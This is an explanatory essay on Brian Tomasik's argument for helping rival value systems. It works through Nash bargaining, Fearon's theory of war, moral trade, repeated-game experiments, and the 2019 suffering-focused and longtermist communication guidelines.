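# Brian Tomasik's "Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems"

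## Background: the case for compromise between value systems

"Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems" is a short essay that Brian Tomasik, a writer on ethics and the long-term future, published in January 2014. A value system here means a set of ultimate aims, such as reducing suffering or preserving ecosystems, together with the people who pursue them. Tomasik advises people with a moral cause to help rival causes when doing so requires little sacrifice, even if they see no worth in the rivals' aims. He argues that their own cause will probably benefit. The advice rests on a theory of bargaining he had set out six months earlier, and is hard to judge without it.

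Tomasik earned a degree in computer science from Swarthmore College in 2009 and worked on Microsoft's Bing search engine until 2013. He writes from the perspective of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that prioritize reducing suffering, especially extreme suffering. In 2013 he helped found the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a think tank that looked for ways to reduce suffering in the long-run future. He wrote essays for FRI and became one of its advisers. FRI had ties to the Effective Altruism Foundation, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. In March 2020 FRI was renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020), or CLR, and its stated focus became s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

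### Two factions and one prize

Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) opens with two imaginary factions. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, with all the suffering they contain, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitats disappear. The factions are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on the whole reachable future. Each has a 50% chance of winning. If a faction values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, its expected value from the race is 50.

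Now suppose the two sides negotiate. The welfarists remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, but they start with the ones the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that the big animals do not depend on. They keep some of every species and add robot animals or simulated wildlife that cannot suffer. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as total victory. Each side then gets a certain 60 instead of a gamble worth 50. The 60 is stipulated, and the argument depends on whether deals like this exist.

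Both sides can gain from compromise because they do not want exactly opposite things. In Tomasik's example, the ecologists care more about diversity and majestic animals than about sheer numbers, while the numbers matter a great deal to the welfarists. The welfarists can therefore get much of what they want while the ecologists lose little. If the ecologists minded the loss of every termite as much as the welfarists welcomed it, each point gained by one side would be a point lost by the other. The best available deals would then lie on the straight line D = 100 − A, where A is the welfarists' score and D is the ecologists'. The expected scores from fighting lie on the same line, whatever the odds, so a deal would offer neither side any gain over fighting. When the conflict is only partial, the line of best deals (economists call it the Pareto frontier) bulges above the line for fighting.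 Tomasik illustrates the bulge with the curve D = 100 − A²/100. Where the welfarists get 50 on this curve, the ecologists keep 75.

A bulge leaves many deals that both sides prefer to fighting. To choose among them, Tomasik uses a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, each measured against what that side could expect from a fight. At even odds, the rule gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63, close to the verbal example.

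Now suppose power is unequal, with the ecologists having an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. Their fallback scores are now 80 and 20 respectively, and the task is to maximise (A − 20)(D − 80). Substituting the curve for D gives (A − 20)(20 − A²/100). Setting the derivative to zero gives 3A² − 40A − 2000 = 0, whose positive solution is A = 33.3, so D = 88.9.

| Welfarists (A) | Ecologists (D) | A − 20 | D − 80 | Product |
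|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 30 | 91 | 10 | 11 | 110 |
| 33.3 | 88.9 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 118.5 |
| 40 | 84 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 44.7 | 80 | 24.7 | 0 | 0 |

Tomasik calculated the curve in two-point steps, so he reports the answer as roughly (34, 88). Either way, the weaker side gets about a third of everything it could want, instead of a one-in-five chance of getting all of it.

Nash showed in 1950 that his rule is the only one to meet four conditions. No other possible deal may make one side better off without hurting the other. Sides in interchangeable positions must get the same. Rescaling either side's numbers must not change the deal, so nobody can compare the welfarists' 13 points with the ecologists' 9. Finally, removing deals that the rule would not have picked must not change its choice. This last condition is the most disputed, and Tomasik notes that other rules follow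 from other conditions. The calculation also assumes that both sides maximise expected value, know each other's preferences and fallback positions, and will keep to the deal. Bargaining is harder with three or more factions, because subgroups may break away to make their own deal and game theorists have at least three competing rules for dividing the gains.

### Where the gains run out

Tomasik acknowledges cases where the argument for compromise weakens or fails. For example, suppose one agent wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and the first is twice as powerful. If both are risk-neutral, they value a guaranteed third of the universe as much as a one-in-three chance of getting all of it. Neither then gains anything by dividing the matter two to one instead of competing for all of it. But both can gain something by trading if they need different resources, such as planets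 for their iron and stars for their energy.

Agents with increasing returns are a harder case because they prefer to gamble. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all available matter M would yield (M/2)², or M²/4, for certain, while a coin toss for the whole would yield M²/2 on average, so this agent would reject an even split. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare and contrasts them with an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself. She needs almost nothing by cosmic standards, so a compromise would protect her against getting nothing while requiring her to give up little.

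Sacred values create a different problem for compromise, because people offered money to give up a holy site often become less willing to negotiate. They may still trade one sacred thing for another, so bargaining remains possible, but the parties have no common unit for measuring what they exchange.

Tomasik's most uncomfortable concession concerns fairness. He acknowledges that a bargain of this sort divides the future by power, so that "might makes right." The welfarists get 33 because they had a one-in-five chance of winning, regardless of the merits of their case. The wild animals in the example take no part in the bargain, and their suffering counts only as far as some powerful faction cares about it. A reader who thinks justice should settle such questions will find little to like here, though Tomasik would answer that the alternative is a fight, which is also decided by power.

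### Waiting for a better price, and fighting anyway

If each side's share in a compromise depends on its power, a small cause that expects to grow has a reason to wait. Tomasik says he would not compromise early on wild-animal suffering for too little in return, because the movement may become much larger. He compares this choice to a startup's decision about whether to sell. Google offered $5.75 billion for the discount site Groupon in 2010. Groupon refused, and by 2012 its market value was below the offer.

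On the curve above, a movement with a 20% chance can settle for 33 today. Suppose that by waiting it will either grow until its chance is 50%, which would earn it a deal worth 61, or collapse and get nothing. If growth has a 40% probability, today's 20% already reflects it, and waiting is worth only about 24. The probability of growth has to exceed about 55% for waiting to be better than settling. A movement should therefore hold out only when it has good reason, beyond ordinary optimism about its own cause, to think that its rivals underrate its prospects.

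Tomasik also raises the obvious objection that people do fight, even though, according to the theory, they would do better to divide the prize. He draws on the standard analysis by the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two states that can either agree on how to divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for the whole sum at even odds. War is then worth $30 to each (half of 100, less 20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Generally, if state A wins with probability p and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, both prefer peace at any division that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. Fearon needs only three assumptions: the states know that there is a true probability of victory, neither side likes risk for its own sake, and the prize is divisible.

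Here the states want exactly opposite things and are risk-neutral, but both still do better by bargaining than by fighting, because war destroys some of what they are fighting over. This partly resolves the problem left open by the paperclips and staples example. If the race itself wastes resources or is dangerous, even risk-neutral enemies can gain by calling it off.

Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational states might miss such bargains. One is that each state has private information about its own strength and a motive to bluff. If both are sure of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy them. The other is that a state may be unable to commit to a bargain. A rising power can promise to make only modest demands once it is strong, but nothing will hold it to the promise, so a declining rival may prefer to fight while it still can. Fearon argues that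 German leaders accepted a serious risk of war in 1914 partly because they feared what a stronger Russia would demand later. Powell (2006) traced several of these commitment failures to one cause, large and rapid shifts in power.

Rivals who see a small movement growing have a reason to crush it early, and the faster it grows, the stronger that reason becomes. Fearon notes that a rising state may do well to give up some of its new strength to avoid attack. A young movement might likewise accept a modest settlement that will still bind it when it is stronger, if it can find a way to guarantee that it will keep its promise.

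Enforcement is the weakest point in Tomasik's scheme. He admits that deals are much harder to uphold in the "wild west" of AI development, where one faction may end up in control with no opposition left to hold it to its word. His companion essay, *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* (2013), contains some of his remedies, including familiar ones such as democracy, trade, the rule of law, and enough transparency that cheaters suffer for it later. The most interesting is what he calls moral blending. If ecologists and welfarists each came to give half their concern to the other's aims, they would choose something close to the compromise policy without needing an enforced contract. He argues that both factions should welcome this change as long as the blend roughly matches their existing power, though a faction that expects to lose members through blending would presumably refuse. He suggests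 that religious tolerance in Europe may have arisen partly this way, after destructive religious wars.

### Moral trade

The same reasoning applies to moral disputes over smaller stakes than control of the universe. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that charities on opposite sides of the gun-control and abortion debates cancel out some of their spending and give the money to a cause that both sides approve of. Tomasik quotes the proposal and wonders why nobody had acted on it. Perhaps each side overrates its own effectiveness, or the more effective side will not accept one-for-one cancellation. Donors may also give partly to show which side they belong to, and a cancelled donation does this less well.

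Ord developed the idea in *Moral Trade* (2015). He defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small personal sacrifice for what they regard as a large moral gain. In another example, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights group and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun-control group, until an onlooker persuades them to send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

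The trade can still appeal to both donors if they disagree about whose lobbying is more effective. Suppose each donor thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other. Each then sees the two gun donations as equivalent to $500 for their own side, because the opposing donation cancels half the effect of their own. They should still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar of their own side's lobbying. Every such trade needs an option that both parties prefer to what would have happened otherwise.

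That last condition creates practical problems. Ord distinguishes factual trust (that Paul is really avoiding meat) from counterfactual trust (that he wouldn't have given it up anyway). Receipts, repeated dealings and money in escrow can help with factual trust, but counterfactual claims are far harder to check, and Paul himself may not know what he would have done without the deal. Ord thinks the problem is smallest for short deals between friends or people of known character.

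Attempts at a larger market have a mixed record. In 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters in different American states who wanted to swap votes, and a federal appeals court later found the practice lawful. Repledge, a site for cancelling out donations to opposing political parties, appeared before the 2012 election and went offline before any trade took place. Its founder had asked the Federal Election Commission for advice, but the commissioners split three to three.

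Moral trade can also harm the values of people outside the deal, and it can reward bad behaviour. Someone indifferent to animals might start eating meat hoping that someone like Victoria will pay him to stop. Ord replies that people would stop making offers if they believed the offers made things worse overall. This seems too optimistic, because each buyer sees the animals saved by her own deal, while the incentive she creates is spread over many strangers. A harmful market could therefore persist for some time.

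### Trade on a cosmic scale, and the problem of threats

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider compromise on the same scale as Tomasik. They ask how the future could come close to the best possible one, and they doubt that most people will converge on the right moral view. They think the most likely route is trade between groups that still disagree. If most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they want. Groups could also trade because they value different places or differ in their patience or attitude to risk. Some might use the same resources for a shared goal, as when people who prize bliss and people who prize wisdom build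 a society of blissful sages. Superintelligent AI might also make contracts impossible to break, which would remove the obstacle that worried both Fearon and Tomasik.

The gains from compromise shrink when both sides value additional resources just as much however many they already have. This is the paperclip problem again, and Moorhouse and MacAskill fear that it may become common, because very rich people will already have satisfied the wants that take few resources and may simply want more of everything. A deal struck early, while most parties can still be satisfied with little, could leave more for everyone else, which counts against Tomasik's case for holding out. Concentrated power is another danger, since a small ruling group may include nobody who holds the best values. Majority rule is also a danger if the majority bans things that a minority prizes.

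Their most serious worry is threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he hands over resources. Tomasik's example excludes such threats because its worst outcome is losing, which is rated 0. Suppose instead that the stronger ecologists could commit to an action, if they won, that the welfarists rate at −50 and that doesn't make the ecologists worse off. The welfarists' fallback drops from 20 to −20 (a fifth of 100, less four-fifths of 50). On the same curve, Nash's rule now gives the ecologists 96 and the welfarists 20, which is only their original fallback, so the threat removes the welfarists' whole gain from compromise without being carried out.

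Some threats might still be carried out. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that on views which weigh bad things more heavily than good ones, even a small share of resources spent on executed threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Suffering-focused views weigh bad things this way, so their holders have the most to fear from hard bargaining, though they may also gain much from trade. In a summary of their Forethought essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at something like 5 to 10% of the best achievable. He calls it a big caveat that his optimism about trade sets s-risks aside. He and Moorhouse are also unsure whether any legal system able to prevent such threats would be stable or acceptable to all sides. CLR later worked on part of this problem by studying safe Pareto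 improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave no side worse off.

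## The 2014 essay: its arguments and how well they hold

Tomasik wrote *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* on 16 January 2014 and last updated it on 17 October 2017. His earlier essay on compromise dealt with bargains between powerful factions, while this one gives a rule of thumb for everyday dealings between causes. Tomasik advises helping another value system when you can do it a lot of good with little sacrifice, and giving up a small benefit when that would spare it serious harm. He advises ending this help if the system's supporters are working against you. He adds that the advice to help applies more strongly to more powerful value systems. He calls his supporting arguments weak, so the case depends on their combined strength.

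### Two booths at a fair

Tomasik's example is a university fair where altruistic groups present their work. One club promotes the text editor Emacs and another promotes its rival, Vi, and each regards the other's editor as harmful. Each club can spend its time on publicity and refreshments for the whole fair, which brings 10 email signups to each club. Or it can work on its own booth, which brings 15 signups to itself and none to the other. The table gives the resulting signups, with Emacs first.

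| | Vi helps the fair | Vi works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| **Emacs helps the fair** | 20, 20 | 10, 25 |
| **Emacs works on its booth** | 25, 10 | 15, 15 |

Because the clubs dislike each other's success, Tomasik has each subtract half a point for every signup its rival gets:

| | Vi helps the fair | Vi works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| **Emacs helps the fair** | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| **Emacs works on its booth** | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

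Whatever Vi does, Emacs scores 10 points more by working on its own booth, and the same is true for Vi. But if both do this, they get 7.5 points each, whereas they would get 10 each if both worked on the fair. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, in which working on the fair counts as cooperating and neglecting it counts as defecting. The first table has the same structure, so the problem would arise even if the clubs felt no hostility towards each other.

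A club that only compares signups per hour will defect. Tomasik replies that the fair may happen again next year, and the Vi club will remember. The game is then an iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which each club can later reward or punish the other's choice today. He says such games tend to produce cooperation, especially over long periods with no definite end.

### How likely must another meeting be?

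Tomasik's numbers are enough to calculate how likely the next fair has to be, though he does not do so. Let w be the loss a club feels for each rival signup. Indifference is w = 0, Tomasik's own case is w = 1/2, and total opposition is w = 1. A club scores 20 − 20w at each fair if both help and 15 − 15w if neither does. If it defects while the other helps, it scores 25 − 10w.

Suppose each club helps until the other defects, and then never helps again. Call the continuation probability, the chance after each fair that the clubs will meet at another, δ. A club that always helps can expect a total of (20 − 20w)/(1 − δ). One that defects gets 25 − 10w now and 15 − 15w at every later fair. Helping is at least as good when

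20 − 20w ≥ (1 − δ)(25 − 10w) + δ(15 − 15w),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (1 + 2w)/(2 + w).

| Hostility (w) | Gain per fair if both help instead of neither | Lowest δ for cooperation | Expected number of fairs at that δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | no end |

The argument from repetition weakens as two causes harm each other more. Hostility makes defection more tempting, because defecting also hurts a rival. It also reduces what the clubs gain by cooperating, to nothing if they are totally opposed. The chance of another fair that each club needs in order to cooperate depends on its own hostility, not the other club's, so the chance must be high enough for the more hostile club. Impatience raises this threshold further. If a patient club needs an 80% chance of another fair, a club that values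 next year's signups at 90% of this year's needs an 89% chance.

The booths are a hard case for Tomasik, though. At w = 1/2, a club loses 10 points by helping, and its rival gains only 12.5. In games of this form, the required continuation probability is the helper's loss divided by the other side's gain. A favour that loses the helper 1 point and gains the other side 10 needs only a 10% chance of another meeting. But the helper's loss has to include any harm the rival's success does to the helper's own aims, so bitterly opposed causes have very few ways to help each other at a small loss.

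### What the tournaments found

Tomasik supports his claim about repeated games by citing *The Evolution of Cooperation*, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Around 1980 Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs played the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both. Tomasik's rule is similar, since he would resume helping once the other side cooperates again.

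The conditions favoured cooperation. In the second tournament, each move had a 99.65% chance of being followed by another, and with those payoffs a 50% chance would have been enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The games averaged 151 moves, a number of meetings that two clubs at an annual fair would take about 150 years to reach.

Later work makes tit for tat's victory look less general. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code for all 63 programs running again and repeated the contest 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the reruns. A more complex variant, which checks every 25 moves whether its opponent is worth cooperating with, won 31%. Programs cooperated on 75% of moves, partly because many entrants already knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament. In a larger field of 272 programs,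 most of the leaders were computer-optimised strategies, which cooperated with one another but exploited weaker players.

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, used the first tournament's scores to test a different format. They split the 15 programs into three groups, sent each group's winner to a final, and calculated the result for all 756,756 possible splits. Tit for tat won only 11% of the time, but the eight programs that never defected first together won 99.7% of the time. The second figure matters more for Tomasik's argument because he is defending a willingness to cooperate first, not one particular program.

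Mistakes are a more serious problem. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) explains that one accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players starts a cycle of alternating retaliation that lasts until another accident. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit for tat lost its lead. More forgiving versions do better, including "generous" ones that don't retaliate against every defection. Moral movements misread each other far more often than 1% of the time, so a sensible version of Tomasik's third rule would withdraw help only after repeated defections. He allows for this when he speaks of rivals who do substantial harm and show no remorse.

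### What people do in laboratories

Experiments with people give a better test than programs do. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools the raw data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. In the repeated games, pairs of subjects played until a random draw ended the game, then started again with new partners. Almost three-quarters of the subjects came from papers that Dal Bó, Fréchette or both had helped write, but the main results also held in other researchers' data.

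Repetition did increase cooperation, but mostly after people had gained experience with the game. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the probability of another round from about 10% to 90% adds only 13 percentage points to first-round cooperation in a subject's first game. By the fifteenth game it adds 61 points, but rival causes seldom get to start over that many times.

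By the seventh game, only 49% of subjects opened by cooperating even where mutual cooperation could sustain itself, against 14% where it could not. The rate was 56% in games where cooperating was the better choice even for someone who thought their partner equally likely to cooperate conditionally or to defect every time, and 16% in the others. For the hostile text-editor clubs, this stricter test raises the required continuation probability from 0.80 to 0.89, or from five expected fairs to nine.

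If the chance of another fair is 90%, a club with no hostility should help if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to reciprocate. At w = 1/2, that threshold rises to 44%. In all 32 combinations, the temptation to defect was smaller, relative to the gains from cooperation, than it is for Tomasik's hostile clubs. In one of the closest, which had a 95% continuation probability, about 60% of the 36 subjects cooperated in the first round of the seventh game. Tomasik is right that repetition helps, but his claim that it "tends to yield cooperation" is too strong for causes that dislike each other.

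Noise was less damaging for people than for tit for tat. In one set of experiments in the survey, each choice had a one-in-eight chance of being reversed, and both players saw the altered choices. Subjects still cooperated, and moved towards strategies that tolerated a bad result or returned to cooperation after a punishment. Errors may do more harm when they are hidden. In a study of 16 people, cooperation was 68% when subjects later learned which bad payoffs were accidental and 21% when they did not. But in a larger experiment, cooperation fell only slightly when players could not see what signals their partners had received.

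Real moral disputes also have more than two sides. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) compared repeated dilemmas with two and four players and found that the larger groups sustained less cooperation. This was true even when only two of the four had to cooperate for the group to succeed, because players then had to work out who could free ride. In one game, letting players chat freely beforehand raised initial cooperation from below 1% to 95%, but the effect vanished when the researchers changed the continuation probability so that cooperation was only barely sustainable. Rival causes can talk to each other, which helps Tomasik's case, but talking will do little for causes that are almost completely opposed.

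### Gratitude, reputation and norms

Besides appealing to repeated games, Tomasik argues that people feel gratitude and a sense of debt even when they have nothing more to gain, so their emotions make their promises credible. At least among individuals, this would ease the commitment problem that Fearon identified between states. It is less clear that a favour to an organisation will be remembered as its staff changes. Tomasik also notes that some people habitually betray those who help them, and advises against helping such people.

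Reputation extends the argument beyond the two parties, because someone known for treating opposing views fairly may get help from people she has never dealt with. Experiments only partly support this. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a study whose payoffs, after rescaling, matched those of the booth game without hostility, with a 90% chance of another round after each one. Fixed pairs cooperated more often as they gained experience. When subjects faced a randomly chosen, anonymous member of a group of 6 or 14 each round, cooperation fell to the level expected in a single game. Telling them about their current partner's record raised cooperation somewhat, but less than keeping the same partner did. Another study found that such information had a stronger effect. A reputation for fairness is therefore most useful in a small community whose members follow each other's conduct and expect to keep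 meeting.

Tomasik's other social arguments are that each act of cooperation strengthens a norm that benefits everyone, and that habits of tolerance contribute a little to international peace. He illustrates the power of norms with the many formerly reluctant states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1980s and 1990s. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because the treaty has written obligations and inspectors, which relations between moral movements lack. He concedes that one person's effect on global cooperation is minuscule, but argues that the stakes are large enough for it to matter.

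Gratitude, reputation, norms and repeated play all require other people to notice what you do and respond to it. These reasons therefore tend to fail together, so having several of them strengthens the case less than the same number of independent reasons would.

Other arguments would hold even if nobody knew how you acted. A utilitarian who cares about people's preferences has some reason not to frustrate them, though Tomasik thinks this matters little compared with the interests of animals and future generations. He also appeals to moral uncertainty, meaning doubt about which moral view is right or which view you would hold after more reflection. With different genes or a different upbringing, you would have held your rival's values, and you may still come to hold them. If other people believe something, that is some evidence that you would believe it too if you were better informed.

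The strength of the argument from moral uncertainty depends on how much credence the rival view deserves. Someone who gives that view a 10% chance of being right should make a sacrifice for this reason alone only if the benefit by the rival view's standards is more than nine times the loss by their own, assuming the two can be compared at all. That fits a rule of helping only when the benefit is large and the sacrifice small. Tomasik says that moral uncertainty adds only "some additional oomph" and that the other arguments are strong enough without it. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on decision theory, contributed a section on superrationality, the idea of cooperating because agents who reason as you do will probably make the same choice. He doubts that it has strong implications for dealings between humans, who may not reason alike.

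### Cheating in secret

Tomasik argues against helping rival causes in public while undermining them in private, even if most of the reasons for being nice depend on others seeing it. A single slip could ruin a reputation, and deceit may show in ways the deceiver doesn't notice. He thinks it best to become someone who really wants to help other value systems, and admits that there may be "a little bit of faith" in this.

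His own example shows why he needs it. The hostile clubs have a 90% chance of another fair after each one. Secretly neglecting the fair gains a club 10 points. If its rival finds out and stops cooperating, the club loses 2.5 points at every later fair, or 22.5 in expectation. A club therefore gains on average by cheating if the chance of discovery is below 44%. That threshold is lower if third parties would also withdraw their help, but then the argument depends on reputation, and a club with a low enough risk of exposure would still gain by cheating.

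Tomasik also argues that ideas like karma and the Golden Rule would not be so widespread if following them were bad for social success. This is weak evidence, because everyone benefits when other people believe in the Golden Rule, so societies would have reason to teach it even if individuals gained by secretly breaking it. A better defence is that people are bad at estimating their chance of being caught, especially when they want to cheat, and that a group with many members can't keep secrets for long. A firm policy protects them from misjudgement. Tomasik treats the rule in roughly this way, as an injunction weaker than those against lying and stealing, because nobody can avoid upsetting some people. He doesn't require cooperation in every case, but he says people who don't cooperate should not go out of their way to hide it.

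### Where niceness fails, and how much to offer

Tomasik admits that the other side may cheat and get away with it, and that cooperation is much harder to restore among many parties. His main example of failure is Barack Obama's attempts to compromise with Republicans. Tomasik thinks the Democrats repeatedly made concessions and got nothing in return. He thinks someone in this position has to go on the offensive, and that people with popular views often do better by standing firm.

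He reads the episode as a failure to retaliate. The calculation above suggests that even a well-played strategy of reciprocity might have achieved little, because two parties competing for the same seats are almost completely opposed. The example also shows a problem with the third part of his rule. Republicans would hardly have agreed that they were the ones defecting, and if each side trusts its own account of who started it, both can stop cooperating while believing that they are following the rule.

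Negotiating and checking also take time, which can outweigh the benefit of small exchanges. A favour from a business partner is easy to see, but a change in a large organisation's policy may have diffuse effects, and the organisation might have made it anyway, an obstacle Ord also found in moral trade.

Tomasik also asks how nice to be, but gives no threshold. If bargains always held and benefits could be freely transferred, he says, you should help whenever the recipient would gain more than you would lose. The recipient could make up your loss, and the two of you could divide the remaining gain. In practice, some favours go unrewarded. Recipients may not notice them, or may feel no debt because they assume you helped out of shared values. Tomasik suggests looking at real examples to find the right balance.

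A rough formula for when to help follows from repeated play. Suppose a favour earns an equal one at the next meeting, but only if the recipient notices it and credits the helper. Helping is then worthwhile when the benefit, multiplied by the chance of another meeting and the chance of credit, is greater than the cost. With an 80% chance of meeting again and a 50% chance of credit, the benefit must be more than two and a half times the cost. The formula's weakness is that it gives no reason to help anyone who cannot return the favour, and Tomasik's advice to favour the powerful has the same implication.

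### The space colonization bargain

Tomasik waits until the end of the essay to apply the rule to people whose main concern is reducing suffering. Many of them fear that space colonization would multiply suffering on a vast scale. He says they should accept other people's ambition to colonize space, provided that the colonizers work harder to reduce the suffering it would involve. He also says supporters of colonization should put their effort into making it more humane and better governed instead of more likely.

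Whether this is a good deal depends on what each side could achieve without it. Suppose colonization has a 90% chance of happening and determined opposition could lower that to 89%. Opposition would then prevent about 1.1% of the expected suffering, so the suffering reducers do better by accepting colonization if the colonizers' precautions would prevent more than that. The colonizers would lose about 1.1% of what they hope for if the opposition went ahead, so they should agree if they would lose less by taking the precautions. Such a bargain is plausible if safeguards can prevent a lot of suffering while sacrificing little of what the colonizers want, but much less plausible if the suffering is inseparable from what they want.

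The two sides would also make their concessions at different times. Suffering reducers would have to drop their opposition now, while many of the colonizers' precautions would matter only once settlements existed. By then the reducers might have no leverage left, and Tomasik names no one who could make the colonizers keep the bargain.

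## Cooperation as a policy: the communication guidelines of 2019

In 2019, people focused on reducing suffering reached an understanding with people who hope for a vast and flourishing future. It covered only how each side would write about the long-term future, a much smaller issue than space colonization. FRI and its parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), acted first.

FRI had long professed cooperation as a value. In *Our Mission*, the institute's former statement of aims, Lukas Gloor promised "a strong focus on cooperation" within a "commonsensical value pluralism", and added that FRI also valued happiness, flourishing and the fulfilment of people's life goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* page in 2026 keeps both phrases but omits these other values. Neither statement names Tomasik, so the wording alone cannot show that his essay influenced it. The Center on Long-Term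 Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* is better evidence because it lists the essay among three key publications from the organisation's early years.

### Niceness as a group interest

*Considering Considerateness* (2017), by Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), extended Tomasik's argument about reputation. They observe that being friendly or reliable usually does only a little good directly, and that the larger benefits come through reputation and trust. Members of a community share these benefits, as well as the damage when one of them behaves badly. They conclude that effective altruists may need to be much more considerate than ordinary morality requires. In a passage that Giving Compass reprinted, they accept that being considerate has drawbacks and is sometimes the wrong choice.

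This gives a group a reason to ask its members for restraint, which Tomasik's essay does not discuss. It also creates a free-rider problem. Suppose holding back takes 3 points from a writer and gives 1 point to each of ten members, including the writer. The group gains 7 points overall, but the writer loses 2 and will need persuading. Readers of the paper raised other difficulties on an online forum. One warned that if considerate people never ask busy experts for help, only inconsiderate people will get it. Another feared that people would use demands for niceness against others.

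Vinding (2020), in *Why altruists should be cooperative*, adds reasons specific to suffering reducers. Nearly everyone agrees that the worst s-risks are worth avoiding, so a friendly movement can draw on widespread, if weak, support that a hostile one would lose. He also thinks the most worrying s-risks probably arise from conflict, and that polarization, hatred and the desire for revenge make them more likely. Altruists who provoke others needlessly could make whatever they care about a target. This argument requires only that rivals become less inclined to retaliate, not that they return favours. Vinding cites Tomasik when he warns that cooperation can become too accommodating. He says people may denounce outsiders to prove their loyalty, but may also give way too easily because they want to conform or fear confrontation.

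### What EAF asked of its own side

The guidelines turned these general arguments into instructions. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, addressed everyone who wrote about the long-term future from a suffering-focused perspective. They first drafted the text in March 2019 and made four requests:

- Reduce the chance that readers will contemplate causing human extinction, mainly by writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks and leaving out how bad the future could be overall.
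- Present suffering-focused views in a balanced way, going "beyond academic norms" to include some of the best arguments against them.
- Promote cooperation and compromise.
- Use vivid descriptions of suffering only where the main point needs them, and put them in context.

The requests covered personal blogs, talks and books as well as scholarly publications. Writers could still circulate riskier material privately among researchers. EAF told writers to choose honesty over cooperation when the two conflicted.

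The requests arose from a worry about people who combine three attitudes. A pessimist thinks the future will probably contain more bad than good. A naive unilateralist thinks people should always maximise expected value as they themselves judge it, even against common sense or everyone else's views. A person who takes ideas seriously acts on explicit beliefs literally and looks for unconventional ways to do so. Someone who is all three might try to cause human extinction or sabotage efforts to prevent it.

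EAF already argued against unilateralism and regarded taking ideas seriously as a core part of effective altruism, so it proposed to advocate pessimism less. This choice is awkward because careful people can be pessimistic about the future, and they might be right, while unilateralism is the main reason the combination is dangerous. Vollmer and colleagues answered that some readers would become unilateralists despite EAF's best efforts.

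They also argued that any association with violence would hurt their own cause. Attempts to cause extinction would probably fail or backfire and so increase suffering. Mistrust could shut suffering reducers out of AI safety research and drive away donors and recruits. In return for restraint, EAF expected regular retreats with leading AI alignment researchers, advice from senior people, and better access to large donors and talent. It thought many of the recommendations were worth following even if others did not reciprocate.

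### What Beckstead asked of the other side

Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder of effective altruism, responded to EAF's document with his own. *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) addressed writers mainly concerned with extinction and other threats to humanity's long-term potential. Five organisations, including Open Philanthropy and CEA, and four individuals, including Ord and MacAskill, endorsed it.

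Beckstead asked these writers to acknowledge that the future could contain great suffering even if humanity survives. He also asked them to mention aims other than preventing extinction, such as avoiding arms races in AI, and to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, for example that it is very valuable for many flourishing generations to exist. He suggested that anyone writing a foundational work consider asking someone familiar with s-risks for comments.

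The request that mattered most to EAF was that writers discuss ways to mitigate astronomical harms. Beckstead said they should do so only if they felt comfortable and thought it plausibly helpful, only with receptive audiences, and only in line with EAF's guidelines. He also told them not to cite work that didn't deserve it or support proposals they found unpromising.

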